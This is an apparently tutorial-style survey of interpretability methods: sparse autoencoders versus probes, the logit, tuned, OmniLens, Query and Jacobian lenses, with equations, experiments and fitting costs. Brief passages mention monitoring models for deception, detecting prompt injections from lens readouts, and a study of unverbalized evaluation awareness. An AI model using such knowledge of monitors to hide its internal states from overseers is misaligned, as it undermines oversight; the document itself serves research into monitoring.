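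The SAEs were no better than linear probes overall, mainly because they learned the wrong directions. Keeping those directions and replacing the encoder with the search barely helped. A classical method that alternates between searching for coefficients and updating the directions did better with up to 500 concepts, reaching 92% accuracy against 83% for the linear probe. With thousands of concepts, it also failed to learn good directions.

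A rough calculation suggests why linear probes can fail here. With a million possible concepts and 100 present at once, a search needs on the order of 920 dimensions to recover them, while a linear readout needs about 20,000. Both figures are only rough guides because they leave out constant factors, but a typical model has 4,096 dimensions, which falls between them. If these concept counts are realistic, a search could in principle recover some concepts that a linear probe cannot.

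We don't yet know whether this happens in language models. According to the paper, no public benchmark holds back known combinations of concepts in natural text. On the eight ordinary classification tasks, the classical method averaged 95.8% on Gemma, only 0.2 points above the linear probe. A user who expects unusual combinations, as in safety monitoring, can still build a small test by hand that includes examples where the concept appears without the concepts that usually accompany it.

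### Discovery instead of action

Peng, Movva and colleagues reply to the negative results in their 2025 paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. A linear probe needs labelled examples and a prompt needs a description, and neither is available for a concept that nobody has thought of. Researchers can use an SAE to find candidate concepts in a large collection of text without any labels, then study those concepts with a better tool.

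This is a good reply to AxBench and the probing tests, because both begin with a list of concepts. But it doesn't justify every use of SAEs. Someone monitoring a model for deception, for example, already knows which concept to look for, and should expect an SAE latent for it to do worse than a probe.

The other tests are directly relevant to discovering concepts. Retraining with new seeds shows how much the list of proposed concepts depends on chance, and combining the lists from several runs may reduce this dependence. The tests on artificial data with unequal concept frequencies show that a search is likely to miss rare concepts.

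The implications of the random-transformer result depend on what the researcher wants to discover. A social scientist looking for patterns in a collection of documents may not mind if an untrained model would have revealed the same patterns, since they are still in the documents. The same result is a serious problem for someone who wants to know what the model has learned.

None of these tests measures how well SAEs help people discover something new. To test this directly, researchers could hide a difference between two sets of texts, or between two versions of a model, and count how often people find it with an SAE. A second group would look for the same difference, in the same amount of time, by reading samples or questioning a language model about them. Without such a comparison, a striking latent shows that an SAE can find something interesting, but not that it finds more than these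 other methods would.

### Do stable concepts exist to be found?

If activations have no definite list of concepts behind them, an SAE can only find convenient ways to divide up the space. Paulo and Belrose lean towards this view. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend the opposite view and derive predictions that could have turned out false.

They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of a few "atoms" from a fixed list, with nonnegative coefficients and directions that are not too crowded. Let p be the probability that a particular atom is present, and let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities for all atoms except the m most common. They prove that an SAE with m latents recovers, to a good approximation, every atom for which

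p ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant. The SAE must have the right L0 and come close to the lowest possible error, and no two atoms may always occur together. A wider SAE has a smaller T(m), so it keeps the common atoms and adds rarer ones. The guarantee is fairly weak. If the probability of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², for instance, the guaranteed number of atoms grows only with the square root of the width, so it takes four times as many latents to double it.

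The theory predicts that many latents in a small SAE will have matches in every larger one, that SAEs trained on different data will share latents, and that a general concept lost through splitting will return in a wide enough SAE. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions with TopK SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents. They used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector: Google's gemini-embedding-2 and the open llama-embed-nemotron-8b.

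About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match, at a similarity of 0.7, in all five larger SAEs. When Peng and colleagues instead matched latents by when the latents were active, the figures were 60% for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26–59% of the directions matched. The baseline was principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance. At most 15% of those directions matched, and usually almost none did.

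The third prediction also held, with a complication. In the Gemini SAE with 512 latents, one latent was active for 88–100% of the texts in each of four groups, whose prefixes were "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, the closest equivalent still covered "ah" but only 24–39% of the texts in each of the other groups, because more specific latents had replaced it there. With 131,072 latents, a general latent again covered 93–100% of every group, but this SAE also had a higher L0. When the researchers gave the narrow SAEs the same L0, coverage no longer dipped at the middle width, so the general latent may have vanished because L0 was too low rather than because of the SAE's width.

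This is compatible with Dorrell's proof that an optimal dictionary never has separate latents for a parent and its child, because that proof concerns SAEs with an L1 penalty and these SAEs have none. It is also compatible with the low overlap between seeds. If SAEs reliably find common concepts but choose among rare ones roughly at random, a very wide SAE will have many latents that don't reappear with another seed. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment, the stable latents were more than twice as active as the unstable ones, which fits this explanation.

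The evidence makes a fixed list of common concepts more plausible, at least for embedding models. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream of a language model next, since it has a separate activation at every token position and may behave differently. The experiment also lacks the control that Heap and colleagues recommend, an untrained model. Frequent patterns in the texts could produce the same latents at every width, whatever the model had learned. If SAEs trained on an untrained embedding model also showed 70% persistence, the stable latents would be evidence about the texts rather than the model.

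## Reading activations through the output vocabulary

A language model's unembedding is a ready-made dictionary with one labelled direction per vocabulary token. The model applies it only after the last layer, whereas a lens applies it to an intermediate activation to get a ranked list of tokens. This requires no sparse autoencoder or labelled examples, but it only works if the unembedding's directions are also meaningful for intermediate activations.

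### The logit lens

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the simplest lens in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. It is called the logit lens, after the technical term for a token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on a text and record the residual stream activation h at one layer and token position.
2. Apply the model's final rescaling, called normalisation.
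3. Multiply the result by the unembedding W_U to get a score for every token.
4. Sort the tokens by score.

As an equation,

scores = W_U norm(h)

In the largest version of GPT-2, the lens turns 1,600 numbers into 50,257 scores at each of the 48 layers, for every position. On a passage describing GPT-3 as "an autoregressive language model", the lens completed "aut" with "oreceptor" at some layers and with the correct "oregressive" at later ones. Very early layers often gave nonsense, the next ones gave words of the right grammatical type, and later ones gave better guesses.

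Each token's score is a separate dot product between the activation and that token's row of the unembedding, so a single gratitude component can raise the scores of "thanks", "thank" and "Thanks" together if their rows are similar.

The logit lens also assumes that all layers share the same coordinates, so that a direction means the same thing in the middle of the model as at the end. In effect, it sets the outputs of all the later layers to zero. The post gives two reasons why this might work. Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, and the usual penalty on large weights favors spreading a change over many layers. Neither reason guarantees that the lens will work, because a model could rotate the vector at every layer and still make the same predictions, and the lens would then produce nonsense.

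A small example without normalisation shows two ways the lens can be wrong. Suppose "all" has the row (1, 0) and "fish" has the row (0, 1). For the activation (1, 2), the lens ranks "fish" first. But if the later layers add (3, 0) to every activation, the final vector is (4, 2) and the model predicts "all". The lens is wrong in this case because it leaves out the added constant. The lens could also be wrong if this layer stores evidence for "all" along (0, 1) and later layers rotate it to (1, 0), because the lens would count that evidence towards "fish".

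### Where the logit lens fails

Both problems occur in real models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B with no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token was often the input token in more than half the layers.

They also measured whether the lens favours some tokens regardless of the text. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's probabilities p with the lens's probabilities q:

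KL = sum over tokens of p × log₂(p/q)

The KL divergence between the model's prediction and the lens's is zero when the two agree. If the model gives "all" a probability of 0.8 and "fish" 0.2, while the lens gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.28 bits. Belrose and colleagues first averaged each token's probability over many texts, so that the divergence would reflect only a consistent preference for certain tokens. It was 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final predictions of two Pythia models of very different sizes.

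A word can therefore rank highly because the lens ranks it highly whatever the input. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) shows this with a language model that processes images. On pictures of cats without dogs, the logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" on the patches showing the cat until about layer 45. The test used only six cat images and six dog images, but it is a good control to copy. Before interpreting a word, researchers can check how it ranks at the same layer on unrelated inputs.

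### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to correct for both the missing constant and the change of coordinates. It gives each layer its own matrix A and bias b, which together form an affine map:

scores = W_U norm(Ah + b)

In the example above, b could supply the missing (3, 0) and A could undo the rotation. Training starts with A as the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and b as zero. It then adjusts both to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction, while the model stays fixed. The target is the model's own prediction, even when that prediction is wrong, so training needs no labels. Belrose and colleagues used 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, and could train a full set of lenses in under an hour on eight graphics processors.

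The tuned lens predicted the final output better than the logit lens across the models tested, and with much less bias. It also relies on directions that affect the model's own output. In one layer of Pythia-410M, the directions whose removal most changed the lens's output also tended to change the model's output most, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

### Why the tuned lens skips ahead

A lens may predict the model's output accurately but describe the steps leading to it poorly. Suppose a model must identify a planet as Mars before it can answer "red" to a question about the planet's colour. If the model's final prediction puts almost all its probability on "red", a lens that gives "Mars" 0.9 and "red" 0.1 at a middle layer diverges from that prediction by 3.3 bits. Swapping the two probabilities reduces the divergence to 0.15 bits. Training therefore penalises the lens for showing the intermediate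 step, even if "Mars" is what the layer has computed.

The tuned lens can show an answer that the layer has not yet computed. If an activation indicates only that a colour is coming, the lens can lower its error by predicting a likely colour. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports this behaviour in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a question with Mars as the intermediate step and "red" as the answer, the tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the model. The logit lens gave meaningless fragments until 58%, but then showed both "Mars" and "red".

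Across six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, the tuned lens found fewer of those concepts than the logit lens. It found almost none in two sets where the researchers read the activation at a full stop or a line break, because the next token there contains little information about the reasoning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a survey, likewise describes the tuned lens as a tool for finding what the model will probably predict, not what it is computing.

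A forecast of the model's final output is enough for some purposes. Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens's layer-by-layer predictions to detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text to hijack a model. Detection was perfect or nearly perfect on five of nine tasks. But a simpler method, measuring how unusual a middle-layer activation was, did at least as well on eight of the nine, so the tuned lens should be compared with a baseline even for this use.

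### What the bias contributes in early layers

The comparison on Sonnet 4.5 also showed that the tuned lens's better predictions in the first third of the model came from the bias b alone. The tuned lens's direction for each token had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the logit lens's direction, so the matrix A changed the directions very little. Without the bias, the two lenses gave almost identical outputs at these depths.

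The bias is the same for every text, so it can improve the average prediction but can't provide information about a particular text. In the toy example, adding (3, 0) makes "all" the top token for (1, 2), (0.5, 1) and most other small activations, which improves the average prediction if "all" is common. A tuned lens used on early layers is worth comparing with a version that learns only b, to see whether the matrix improves the predictions.

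A trained lens also depends on its training text. *Sparse Readout Prism* found that lenses fitted on English and on Chinese indicated different languages for the same activation. A trained lens can also work less well on a different type of input. *LatentLens* (2026) compared the tuned lens with the logit lens on the parts of a language model's input that represent an image. The tuned lens made fewer of the readouts interpretable for three of the four pairs of models, and 1.8 percentage points more for the fourth.

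A list of top tokens can't show that a concept is absent. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies function vectors, which make a model perform a task when researchers add them to its activations, and finds some that work even though the logit lens can't decode them. The paper also uses a restricted tuned lens that can rescale each entry of an activation but can't rotate the space. A failure with this lens seems to be weak evidence that a vector can't be decoded, because a lens that can rotate the space might still succeed. The paper, however, argues that such a failure is especially strong evidence.

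### OmniLens and the cost of training

A full matrix for every layer becomes expensive in a large model, especially for someone who also wants to read the inputs and outputs of each attention and feedforward part. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, reduce the cost with a method called OmniLens. They replace the full matrix with

A = I + cBC

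where I is the identity, c is a fixed scale, C compresses the activation to 64 numbers and B expands them back to full size. For activations of 4,096 numbers, a full matrix and bias have 16.8 million learned values, while this version has about 0.5 million. For Llama 3.3 70B, they trained 482 lenses with about 0.5 billion values in total. Full matrices would have needed 32 billion.

On GPT-2 small, the average divergence from the model's prediction rose only from 0.543 to 0.600. But the compression has to be part of training. Training a full matrix and then cutting it to 64 dimensions raised the final layer's divergence by 54%, compared with at most 7% for a matrix trained at that size.

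Scoring the whole vocabulary at every position also takes a lot of memory. OmniLens can instead compare only the tokens to which the model assigns the highest probabilities. With 256 tokens, peak memory on GPT-2 small fell from 16.3 to 4.7 gigabytes. But training then doesn't prevent the lens from ranking an irrelevant token outside the 256 first, and this version worked badly in early layers. A second version adds a random sample of the remaining tokens, weighted so that the estimate is correct on average. It used 8.2 gigabytes, and its early-layer divergence was 1.06, close to the 1.02 from training on the full vocabulary, so it is the better choice for comparing layers.

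Applying lenses throughout a model also showed that their readings can be a poor guide to where to intervene. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the outputs of feedforward layers looked least toxic through the lens, but editing them reduced toxicity the most. The inputs to those layers looked much more toxic, yet editing them made the model's output worse. OmniLens needs fewer resources than the tuned lens but trains on the same target, so there is no reason to expect its lenses to skip ahead to the model's final output any less.

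### Maps for one relation or one input

Other linear maps aim at a narrower target than the whole output. Hernandez and colleagues (2024) built a separate map for each relation, such as "plays the instrument", which takes the activation for "Miles Davis" to one for "trumpet". They used the Jacobian J, the matrix that describes how small changes in one vector change another. If s is the activation for the subject and o the one for the object, then near a known example (s₀, o₀),

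o ≈ o₀ + J(s − s₀)

This map is again a matrix and a bias. It shows that the instrument is easy to extract from the model's activations for "Miles Davis". It doesn't show that the model is using that information, because we chose to look for the instrument when we chose the map. Each relation needs its own map, and as the country and company examples earlier showed, some relations have no good one.

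A linear map can also be exact if it only has to work for one input. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) uses the fact that many of a transformer's nonlinear operations multiply a vector by something that depends on that vector. The function Swish, for example, multiplies x by a gate, sigmoid(x). At x = 2, the gate is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. If we freeze the gate at 0.88, we get a linear map that is exact at x = 2, but at x = 1 it gives 0.88 instead of 0.73. The ordinary derivative at x = 2 is 1.09, and using it as the linear map would give 2.18 at that point instead of 1.76.

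Golden freezes the gates, the attention weights and the normalisation factors at the values they take on a given text. The model's final activation then equals the sum of the input tokens' starting vectors, each multiplied by its own matrix. The error was below one part in ten trillion for models of up to 14 billion parameters. Computing the matrices for an eight-token text took 10 to 20 seconds.

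An exact match on one text is no evidence that a matrix will work on another, because infinitely many matrices can turn a given nonzero input into a given output. Golden's matrices are more informative than an arbitrary choice because they contain the gates and attention weights the model used. However, they take those values as given, so they can show how information from "bridge" reached the output, but not why the model attended to "bridge". The matrices also change with every text and are inaccurate even for small changes to the same text, so a direction found in one of them has no fixed meaning elsewhere. Golden used maps of individual layers to insert concepts into unrelated text, which suggests that parts of these maps carry over, but each part would need its own test.

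### Reading SAE latents with Query Lens

A lens can also help to label the latents of an SAE. Researchers often apply the logit lens to a latent's decoder direction v to see which tokens it promotes. This captures only the direct effect, in which v stays in the residual stream until the unembedding reads it. Later layers also respond to v and add their own outputs. If J₁ and J₂ are the Jacobians of the next two layers' outputs, a small amount of v becomes

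v + J₁v + J₂v + J₂J₁v

The logit lens keeps the first term and drops the other three, which are indirect effects. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, June 2026) keeps all four terms and then applies the unembedding.

It also produces a second list, of the inputs that activate the latent. It starts from the latent's encoder row, works back through the earlier layers to the starting vectors, and ranks tokens by how much replacing the current token with each one would raise the latent's reading. The two lists can differ. For example, a latent that responds to "thanks" might promote "for".

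Lee, Bang and colleagues checked 25 tokens from each list against the model's behaviour. The input score is the share of a latent's most strongly activating tokens that appear on the list. The output score is the same share for the 25 tokens promoted most by turning the latent up. For inputs, the table uses the better of two versions of the logit lens.

| Model | Input: logit lens | Input: Query Lens | Output: logit lens | Output: tuned lens | Output: Query Lens |
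|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 11.7% | 39.3% | 12.6% | 12.0% | 15.2% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 2.1% | 21.8% | 6.1% | 5.4% | 10.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.7% | 14.1% | 7.8% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.6% | 21.7% | 8.3% | 8.1% | 9.4% |

Query Lens improves on the logit lens by a large margin for inputs but only a small one for outputs, where the two methods' confidence intervals overlap in the last two models. Even the best output list misses about 85% of the tokens that the latent promotes most. Increasing a latent's activation and recording which token scores rise did nearly as well on those two models, although the best setting varied between models. The lists are useful as a first guess at a label, to check against real passages and interventions.

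The tuned lens does no better than the logit lens here because it is trained on whole activations, which contain many concepts at once and look very different from a single latent's direction. Query Lens avoids this mismatch by using the model's own Jacobians, but it computes them on a reference text. Later layers respond differently in different contexts, so a latent's token list may change with the reference text.

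## Fitting the Jacobian lens

The tuned lens skips ahead because it is trained to predict the model's output. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens (J-lens) in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It also uses one matrix per layer, but they compute the matrix from the model's derivatives instead of training it. They measure how small changes to an activation affect the model's final layer, and average the results over many texts. They assume that a concept the model could put into words has a direction at each layer that, on average, makes the model more likely to say the word, now or later.

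*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic asked an outside researcher to write, explains why using the Jacobian might work better than fitting a map to the model's final activations. If an activation contains "basketball", a fitted map also captures whatever later layers usually compute from "basketball". A Jacobian measures the response to a tiny extra amount of "basketball", which is too small to trigger those computations.

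### From derivatives to a readout

Let h_ℓ,t be the activation after layer ℓ at position t, and let h_final,t′ be the activation at the end of the model at position t′. The Jacobian ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t is a square matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number in h_final,t′ changes as the j-th number in h_ℓ,t increases. Attention only moves information forward, so t′ is never before t.

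Each pair of positions in each text has its own Jacobian, and the J-lens matrix for layer ℓ is their average:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all t, all t′ ≥ t and all texts

A Jacobian from a single text mixes a direction's general tendency to make the model say a word with its particular use in that text. The average is meant to keep the general tendency. To read an activation h, we multiply it by the matrix and then apply the model's usual last steps:

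lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens.

In the earlier example, "all" had the unembedding row (1, 0) and "fish" had (0, 1). Suppose the later layers rotate (0, 1) to (1, 0) and (1, 0) to (0, −1). The rows of J are then (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and an activation of (1, 2) becomes (2, −1). The J-lens correctly ranks "all" first, while the logit lens ranks "fish" first. If the later layers also add (3, 0) to every activation, J stays the same, because the derivative of a constant is zero. So the J-lens corrects for a change of coordinates, as the tuned lens's matrix does, but has no equivalent of the tuned lens's bias. Without a bias, the J-lens is worse at predicting the output, but a word can't rank highly just because later layers always add evidence for it. A component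 shared by all activations at layer ℓ can still make a word rank highly, though.

### The computation

The procedure relies on the backward pass, the algorithm that normally works out during training how each weight affects the loss. Here it works out how each activation affects one number at the end of the model. For activations of d numbers, the steps are:

1. Run the model on a text and store the activations at every layer and position.
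2. Pick one of the d numbers in the final activation, add it up over all positions, and run a backward pass from this sum.
3. At each layer, average the resulting derivatives over positions. This gives one row of that layer's matrix.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the other d − 1 numbers.
5. Do the same for every text and average the matrices.

Each backward pass goes through all the layers, so it produces a row for every layer at once. Gurnee and colleagues use 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text like the model's pretraining data. For a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, this takes about 4.1 million backward passes, which the code can run in batches. The result is a matrix of 16.8 million numbers for each layer.

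Step 2 sums over later positions, whereas the formula averages over them. According to its documentation, Anthropic's reference code, *jacobian-lens*, sums over target positions and then averages over source positions. When all texts have the same length, every pair of positions gets the same weight, and the matrix is larger than the average by a constant factor, which the normalisation removes. A text of 128 tokens has 8,256 such pairs, and in 128 of them the source and target positions are the same. These 128 pairs probably contribute more to the matrix than their number suggests, because the residual stream carries an activation directly to the final layer at its own position.

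### A two-step question, layer by layer

*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applies both lenses to Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". To continue with "eight legs", the model has to identify the animal as a spider, although the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

In the lower layers that the article shows, the logit lens gives possible next words such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. With the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24. At layer 25, the list shifts to body parts such as "legs" and "claws". The J-lens shows the intermediate step, the spider, about five layers earlier than the logit lens.

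On the earlier question about the colour of Mars, the J-lens showed "color", and then "Mars" and "red". At the depths where it showed "color", the logit lens gave only fragments.

Arithmetic is a stricter example because its steps have a fixed order. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which has intermediate values of 21 and 42 and an answer of 49. None of the three numbers ranked highly in the first third of the model, and then all three rose together. From about 71% of the way through, they separated in the right order. First 21 reached the top, then 42 about 8 percentage points later, and 49 reached it only in the last few layers.

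### Six sets of known intermediate concepts

Someone who already knows the answer can easily interpret a list of words as sensible. To compare the lenses more fairly, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts for which they knew the intermediate concept in advance. The sets cover multi-step factual questions, associations, multilingual questions, the order of arithmetic operations, rhymes planned in poetry, and typos. The concept is always a single token that neither appears in the prompt nor is the model's next word. For each prompt, they chose one position at which to read the activation.

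Their measure, pass@k, is the share of intermediate concepts that appear among a lens's top k tokens at any layer. If the concepts in four prompts have best ranks across layers of 1, 4, 30 and 600, then pass@1 is 25%, pass@10 is 50% and pass@100 is 75%. They plotted pass@k against the logarithm of k and used the area under the curve as the lens's score, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1.

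The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small for factual questions and associations but large for the other four. The tuned lens came last, as described in the previous section.

The comparison may understate the J-lens's advantage in earlier layers. As the reviewer points out, a concept is often still present in late layers, where the logit lens works well, and pass@k gives full credit for finding it there. On the other hand, the J-lens's inventors built the test and used only concepts with single-token names, so it can't measure how often the lens misses concepts that take several tokens to write.

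However, the J-lens did worst at matching the model's next-token predictions. Through most of the model, its probabilities were further from those predictions than the logit lens's were, and the tuned lens's were the closest at every depth. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as an advantage, and they are probably right when the goal is to find intermediate steps. But a poor score is not evidence that a J-lens works, since a random matrix would also score badly. Anyone who fits a new J-lens needs to test it on examples with known intermediate concepts, and Anthropic published its six sets of these with the code.

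### Variants of the recipe

Gurnee and colleagues varied most parts of the fitting procedure on Sonnet 4.5 and found that most choices made little difference. They measured how well each version recovered the known concepts and how much the output changed when they removed a concept's direction from the activations.

The definition of the Jacobian lens uses the model's final layer, but the default lens on Sonnet 4.5 stops at the layer before it. Including the final layer sometimes added noisy words to the readouts, perhaps because that layer specialises in adjusting the next-token probabilities. Stopping one layer early, with an ordinary mean, recovered slightly more concepts.

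The target matters much more in looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that a lens targeting the final state failed to give usable readouts on two such models. Choosing other targets fixed the problem without any change to the fitting procedure.

Another choice is whether to count an activation's effects on later tokens. A version restricted to the current position is closer to the logit lens, while a version restricted to later positions measures only how the activation can affect the rest of the text. According to the reviewer, the paper's tests show that versions limited to a single position only slightly outperform the logit lens, so most of the J-lens's advantage comes from counting effects on later tokens.

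The review gives a plausible reason using the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", where the model retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan", before it needs the word. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next token there but quite likely to come up later. Even so, Gurnee and colleagues found the single-position version qualitatively better than the logit lens in earlier layers, an improvement that the pass@k score would largely not reflect.

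Changing an activation can also change which positions later layers attend to. The frozen-attention variant ignores this effect in the backward pass and follows only the information that attention moves. Freezing attention sometimes gave directions with a larger effect on the output. A related variant, the R-lens, changes how the backward pass handles normalisation and other nonlinear operations. The collection *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* includes both R-lenses and ordinary J-lenses for models with up to 122 billion parameters, which makes them easy to compare directly.

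Some Jacobians are much larger than others, so a few can dominate the mean. Gurnee and colleagues tried taking the median of each entry instead, but this barely changed the results. They also considered leaving out extreme positions and texts. Skipping the first few tokens did not meaningfully help on Sonnet 4.5, but it is a sensible precaution on other models, where these tokens often have activations with extremely large norms. The reviewer skipped four positions for this reason, and the looped-transformer experiments skipped 16.

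The J-lens can be fitted on a small number of texts. With 10, it already beat both other lenses, and increasing the number to 1,000 brought modest gains. According to the documentation for *jacobian-lens*, about 100 texts are enough for a usable lens. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used 24 for a lens on Qwen3-8B. A small sample is fine for exploring a model, but a conclusion that depends on the exact rank of a word should also hold in a second lens fitted on different texts.

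### Fitting costs on open models

Fitting a lens takes roughly one backward pass per text for each entry in an activation, so using fewer texts saves a lot of computation. Several people have fitted lenses on ordinary computers. The online chapter *The Jacobian lens* describes a fit for the smallest model in the table below, and *jspace-lenses*, a collection of lenses for open models, gives the time for a DeepSeek coding model. The reviewer tried the largest model to test scaling.

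| Model | Hardware | Texts | Total time | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | laptop | 100 | about 11 hours | 7 minutes |
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | Apple M4 laptop | 40 | about 6 hours | 9 minutes |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | eight H200 processors | 4 | about 1 hour | 15 minutes |

At 15 minutes per text, the full recipe of 1,000 texts would take those eight processors more than ten days. The looped-transformer study used all 1,000 texts, on one to three of Nvidia's B200 processors. It tracked the relative shift in the average matrix as texts were added. By the end, the shift was at most 0.016 for one of the looped models and about 0.005 for a Qwen lens. The DeepSeek lens, with its 40 texts, ended at about 0.05. A small shift means the average has settled, which helps in deciding when to stop adding texts, but it doesn't show that the readouts are correct.

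A different collection, also called *jspace-lenses*, uses random combinations of the final activation's entries to reduce the number of backward passes. It lists 32 of these combinations for Qwen2.5-7B, whose activations have 3,584 entries. If it runs 32 passes per text, this would be a 112-fold reduction. Multiplying each result by the random vector that produced it gives the right matrix on average, with random error that shrinks as the number of vectors grows.

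*Lexical Reference Frames* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that fitting a J-lens took 18 and 44 times as long as setting up the rival and reading the test texts with it. After that, each reading takes less compute with the J-lens, which needs only one matrix multiplication, so the J-lens compares better as people read more texts. But a fit applies to only one version of a model, so someone studying how a model changes during training has to repeat it for every checkpoint.

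Many users won't need to fit a lens themselves. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens* page offers lenses for 36 open models, the largest of which is Llama 70B. solarkyle's *jspace lenses* provides five more for Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 models of up to 27 billion parameters, each fitted on 75 to 100 texts.

### Mistakes that leave no visible sign

A wrongly fitted lens can still give believable words. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* describes four wrong attempts that all returned plausible numbers. The errors were found only by comparison with a published lens. It is easy to misnumber the layers, because "layer ℓ" in Anthropic's code means the activation that leaves layer ℓ, not the one that enters it.

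*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* describes two useful checks. First, replacing J with the identity matrix must reproduce the logit lens exactly. Second, when an activation is changed slightly and the model is rerun, the final activation must change by the amount that the Jacobian predicts. The largest relative error in the second check was below one in a million with 64-bit numbers. 32-bit numbers were not precise enough because rounding hid the small changes.

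These checks catch errors in the readout and the derivatives, but not mistakes such as averaging over the wrong positions or targeting the wrong layer. To catch those, it also helps to fit a lens for a model that has a published one and compare the two matrices.

### The layers where readouts make sense

Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100 by depth, so that layer 38 is 38% of the way through a model. On this scale, J-lens readouts make sense from about layer 38 to about layer 92. They call this range the workspace.

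Several measurements change near layers 38 and 92. Before layer 38, the scores look like random noise, with no small group of tokens standing out, and the top word at one position does little to predict the top word at the next. Between layers 38 and 92, a few tokens score much higher than the rest, and the same word often stays at the top across neighbouring positions. After layer 92, the top words again change from position to position, and they increasingly match the model's next token. The J-lens vectors also fall into three blocks, with similar geometry within each block and different geometry between blocks.

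The J-lens adds the most over the logit lens in the first part of the range, from about layer 38 to layer 58, where it finds concepts that the logit lens mostly misses. From about layer 62, the two become steadily more alike, and in the last few layers all three lenses give nearly the same output.

The noise before layer 38 may mean that the model hasn't yet formed concepts it could put into words, or that the average Jacobian is too crude to find them across so many later layers. To look for a change at layer 38 without using the lens, Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit …". In early layers, the activation moved gradually from one country to the other as they changed the blend. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. The model's processing does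 seem to change there, but the experiment doesn't rule out that earlier layers contain concepts the lens can't read.

The range comes from Claude models, and other people have begun to apply it to their own models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) converts 38–92% into layers 24 to 58 of a model with 63 fitted layers. The advantage is that this fixes the layers before anyone sees the results. But the range may not transfer exactly. For Gemma 3 4B it would start at about layer 13, whereas "spiders" first appeared at layer 21 (62% of the way through). One prompt can't establish where Gemma's range begins, but repeating the measurements on the new model is safer than copying the percentages.

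### J-lens vectors and the J-space

The J-lens also supplies a dictionary, with one direction per token. Many models' final normalisation divides a vector by its overall size and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes these gains as a diagonal matrix Γ. If u is a token's row of the unembedding, written as a column, the token's J-lens vector is

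v = J_ℓᵀ Γ u

The token's score is the dot product of v and h, divided by a number that is the same for every token. Ranking tokens by this dot product therefore gives the same order as the full readout. In the rotation example, which has no normalisation, the vector for "all" is (0, 1), the direction in which that layer stores evidence for "all".

Gurnee and colleagues define the vectors as the rows of W_U J_ℓ, which leaves out the gains Γ. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) first folds the gains into the unembedding. Without this step, using the vectors separately may give a ranking that doesn't match the lens. The paper also shows that a small step along v raises the token's score fastest on average across contexts.

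Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that are sums of at most k J-lens vectors with nonnegative coefficients, where k is usually no more than 25. They limit the number of vectors in each sum because there are more J-lens vectors than dimensions.

Despite its name, the J-space is not a subspace. In three dimensions with k = 2, each pair of vectors gives a flat wedge with its tip at the origin, and the J-space consists of all these wedges together. Adding a point on one wedge to a point on another usually gives a point on neither, which could not happen in a subspace. For larger k, the wedges become k-dimensional cones, one for every choice of k tokens. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point on any of these cones, and the difference is the remainder. (The paper's formal appendix writes this step as a projection that would also allow negative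 coefficients, so an implementation has to enforce the nonnegative rule itself.)

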